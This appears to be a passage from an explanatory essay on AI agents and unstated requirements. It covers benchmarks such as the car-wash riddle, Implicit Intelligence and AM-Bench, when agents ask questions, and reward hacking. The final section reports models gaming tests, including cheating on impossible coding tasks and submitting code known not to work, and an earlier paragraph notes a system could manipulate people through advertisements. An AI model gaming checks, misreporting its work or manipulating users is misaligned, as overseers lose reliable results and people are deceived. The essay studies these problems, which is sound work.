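That assumption rules out the perverse explanations, but a robot can't use it to find where a generally competent designer has made a mistake. It is still an open question whether a few modest assumptions are enough for that. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

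They also warn that a system acting on inferred preferences may get a better result by changing what people do than by serving the preferences they already have. For example, it could show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from their purchases that they really like the product.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

Unlike these robots, language models are trained on people's explanations of one another's behavior. Writing is a kind of behavior, so the theorem still applies in principle, but we can reasonably assume that people often mean what they write. A language model could also give the Lavaland robot a better prior, since its training text includes the facts that lava destroys things and that people like gold.

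Models don't always apply what they have learned. In a well-known test question, someone who wants a clean car lives 100 meters from a car wash and must choose whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking in every version of this question. Across three scenarios of this kind, those six answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

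The distance doesn't matter to a person who has noticed the problem, but it affected the models' choices. The unstated requirement made them somewhat more likely to choose driving at any distance, but they still leaned towards walking when the distance was short, much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop.

A model could fail a task because it doesn't know that a car wash needs a car or because it doesn't apply this knowledge. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) separates these causes by asking about a physical fact on its own and also setting a task that depends on it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) concludes that such failures come mainly from not applying the knowledge.

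It also found the opposite error. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to answer as if the hidden requirement applied even when the researchers had removed it. This is like telling someone to drive to the car wash when they only want to buy a gift card there. Prompts that made the models mention requirements helped when a requirement applied, but made this error more common.

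Instructions on how to reason can help, but the benefit may shrink in longer prompts. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested a structured prompt on the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only 20 runs per condition. The prompt made the typical response about 69 percent slower. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reported that the same structure gave the right answer every time in a 10-line prompt but at most 30 percent of the time in a 60-line prompt like those companies use in products.

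One riddle is a poor measure of common sense, and later models may have learned the answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving in *The Model Says Walk*, but in the study that found both kinds of error, it was among the models that apply hidden requirements too rarely.

### What agents do when nobody states the rules

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests in a simulated iPhone environment. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent should also switch the sound to mono and center the balance so that both people hear all of the audio at the same volume. In another, a user asks the agent to delete old documents but expects it to spare active projects and files without backups.

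The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. Extra thinking time raised the scores of two models by about 1.5 percentage points and didn't help the others. Many failures occurred because the agents acted without first checking their environment, such as the calendar or the current settings.

These figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells training data.

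*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same tasks with and without the missing information. It ran seven versions of each of 48 tasks on five models, each with four *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools). Each combination was tried three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows five of the seven versions.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
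|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents nearly always followed a constraint when they could read it. When nobody stated it, they finished just as many tasks but broke it in every one. A designer who checked only whether the tasks were finished would not have noticed a difference.

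Some of these constraints may have been impossible to guess. In one task, the full instructions forbid access to certain private information, but the version with missing constraints omits that rule. An agent that then reads the information may have common sense and still lack permission. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can be very good at following stated rules and poor at inferring unstated ones.

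### When should a system ask?

An agent that can't infer a constraint could ask about it. The agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment were free to ask questions, but nobody answered. To estimate the effect of answering, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same agent's result on the fully stated task.

The estimated share of runs that finished the task within the rules rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing. Since agents succeed about 76 percent of the time when they have full information, they probably asked in only about 4 percent of the runs with missing constraints. The agents seem to have asked mostly when they couldn't continue, and a missing constraint didn't stop them.

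How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. With one harness, agents asked in 26.6 percent of the incomplete tasks on average, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. So developers may be able to get agents to ask more often without training a new model.

Asking also takes up the designer's time. Suppose a question takes her a minute and has a 1 percent chance of preventing a mistake. It is worth asking only if the mistake would take up more than 100 minutes of her time. A reward that rests on 50 assumptions could lead to 50 such questions, and the designer may start approving things without reading them. If the agent stays cautious instead of asking, it will miss unexpected benefits such as the pot of gold.

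To choose which assumptions to ask about, the agent needs a rough idea of how likely each one is to fail and how much harm that would do. It also has to think of the question, which is easier once it has found an exploit, because the exploit is a case the designer may have overlooked.

### Reporting a loophole instead of using it

A system that recognizes a loophole may still use it. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained, for example, submitted code it had just described as not solving the problem. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), leading models frequently cheated on coding tasks that had no honest solution, and stronger models generally cheated more.

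*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examines whether models that have a way to report faulty tasks will do so instead of reward hacking. In some conditions, the models have access to a written policy that defines reward hacking as getting a passing score without a correct, general solution. The policy lists examples, such as changing the tests, and forbids anything else that fits the definition. The designer therefore doesn't have to list every exploit, as long as the model can recognize new ones and follows the policy.

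A designer can also look for loopholes before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied language models that grade answers and are the only source of reward. For each known type of bad answer, the researchers measured how often the grader accepted it and how often the untrained model produced it. Using both measurements, they correctly predicted which type the model would exploit in three of the four runs where they had blocked one type. Predictions based only on the grader's error rate were wrong in all four. So a large loophole may do little harm if the model rarely produces the answers that exploit it. Four runs is a small sample, though, and the method covers only types of bad answer already identified.

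Training also has to reward reporting a fault more than exploiting it. Suppose an honest solution and an exploit each earn 1 point, but the developers catch 30 percent of exploits and give those nothing. An exploit then earns 0.7 points on average, so a report has to earn more than that. But if every report earns 0.8 points, the agent does better by reporting a fault, real or not, than by honestly attempting any task it would solve less than 80 percent of the time. The developers would have to reward only reports of real faults, and somebody would have to check each report.
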